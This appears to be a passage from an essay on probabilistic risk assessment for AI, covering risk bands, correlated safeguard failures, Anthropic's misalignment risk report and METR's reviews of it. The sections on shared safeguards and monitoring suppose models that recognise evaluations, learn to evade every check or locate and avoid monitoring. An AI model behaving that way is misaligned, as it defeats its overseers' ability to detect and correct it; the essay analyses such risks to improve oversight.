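Engineers supply the missing factors with *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method that became prominent during the Apollo space programme. Analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster and estimate how likely each one is. At a nuclear plant, for example, they look for sequences that end in damage to the reactor core.

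Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted the method to general-purpose AI. An assessor works roughly as follows:

1. List aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, and look for hazards connected with each.
2. Trace the pathways by which a hazard could lead to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
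3. Place the likelihood and the severity of each pathway in a band, using test results, expert judgement and reference examples.
4. Record the evidence and assumptions behind each band. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card for the whole system.

Engineers can estimate a power grid's risk of failure by combining the known failure rates of its generators, breakers and lines. They can't do the same for a neural network because it has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may also fail in ways that no diagram includes. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

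As with the cells of a risk matrix, multiplying bands gives a range for the expected loss, and each step of a pathway widens that range. For example, an agent might leak confidential data only if it comes across the data, it tries to send them out, and the access controls fail. The assessor puts the probability of each step, given the steps before it, between 1 and 10 per cent, and the damage between $10 million and $100 million. The expected loss is then between $10 and $100,000. It reaches either extreme only if all four estimates are at the same end of their bands. If the estimates are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 95 per cent of the possibilities lie between about $80 and $13,000.

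With that range, a company that could tolerate an expected loss of $1 million would know the agent was well within its limit, while a company with a limit of $1,000 would know it needed better data. The range also shows which step to study, since halving the uncertainty about one step narrows the overall range.

Listing a system's aspects systematically should make assessors less likely to overlook a pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample margin for any pathways they miss, though its size is a matter of judgement.

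### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once, such as safety training, filters and monitoring, an approach engineers call *defence in depth*. The simplest way to account for this in a risk estimate is to multiply the safeguards' failure rates, which can produce extremely small numbers.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the ten fail independently and any one of them is enough to prevent harm, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, the probability is 10 per cent, ten times the single safeguard's.

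Realistic cases lie between these two and can be much closer to the second than the average failure rate suggests. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a common cause that defeats all ten safeguards, such as a model that has learned to recognize and evade every check. Suppose also that the safeguards otherwise fail independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall failure rate at 10 per cent.

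| Relationship between the ten safeguards | Failure rate of each | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.00000001% |
| A 1% chance of a common cause | 10% | 1% |
| Always fail together | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who tested each safeguard separately would measure 10 per cent in every row, so separate tests can't distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. Adding an eleventh safeguard that is vulnerable to the same cause would leave the probability at 1 per cent.

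Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques against seven general *failure modes*, conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. These include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers being unwilling or unable to accept the trade-offs of safety, such as lost performance. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though they also find notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't provide a measured correlation to use in a calculation. It also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they studied.

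A less reliable safeguard can reduce risk more than a more reliable one if it fails independently of the safeguard already in place. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5 per cent chance of harm. Adding one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2 per cent chance.

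Strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on, are a possible common cause of this kind. Anthropic's August report first claims that the models are unlikely to have them. Several later claims depend on this one because they treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. If the first claim is wrong, severe misalignment is more likely to exist and monitoring is less likely to stop it, so two factors in the product rise together.

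Anthropic seems to have allowed for some of this. It considers harm from unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be stopped, compared with "likely" for the other kinds. Multiplying the factors is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier factors as given, but it is unclear whether that one-step reduction is large enough. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

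Anthropic also argues that a model causing harm through internal use would probably make several attempts, that monitoring would cover many of them, and that staff would notice at least one. If monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one in 60. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the model can tell where the monitoring is and avoid it, the figure falls to about 86 per cent, and no number of attempts could raise it above 90 per cent.

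The argument is also weak when a single action is enough to cause harm. Anthropic (2025) recognized this in the full text of its pilot report, where it gave strong reassurance about pathways that require long, reliable execution and evading detection, but less about harm from one-off actions.

### Words, numbers and limits

A risk rating can support a decision only if someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review from the University of Oxford and other institutions, finds unresolved problems at every stage of managing these risks, including estimating severity and likelihood and determining which risks to accept. Most AI-specific standards predate frontier models and cover narrower systems.

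Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three groups: those on which scientists lack consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where an agreed method exists but organizations don't apply it properly. These groups need different remedies. Estimating the chance that a model hides its behaviour from every test is a research problem, but developers need no new science to write down an acceptable level of risk before the analysis begins, which is standard practice in other industries.

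Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm for the most serious risks. They can express the estimate as a number, a position in a matrix or just a word such as "moderate". They also commit to defining in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, using tiers based at least partly on a model's capabilities.

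There are good reasons to describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, and that their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Nobody knows how often either happens. Putting the risk of catastrophe at 0.3 per cent would suggest a precision that the evidence lacks, and people would probably quote the figure without its assumptions. Measuring the rarest outcomes directly would also take millions of test runs, and no realistic test exists for many of them.

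These are strong arguments against giving a single exact figure, but weaker arguments against giving a range. "Between one in 10,000 and one in 100" expresses as much uncertainty as "low" does, and it gives readers a specific claim to dispute. They can also compare it with a limit, and later evidence can show that it was too high or too low. If Anthropic had published such ranges, outsiders could have seen how much its estimate rose in June and July and checked whether the evidence supported increases of that size.

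Outside reviewers can test the argument behind a risk rating, though a rating expressed in words limits what they can confirm. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim in February that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. This threat is different from misalignment, but it received the same kind of rating. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in an updated review.

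METR then reviewed the August rating for misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Two reviewers could both call the risk low even if one put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the other at 3 per cent.
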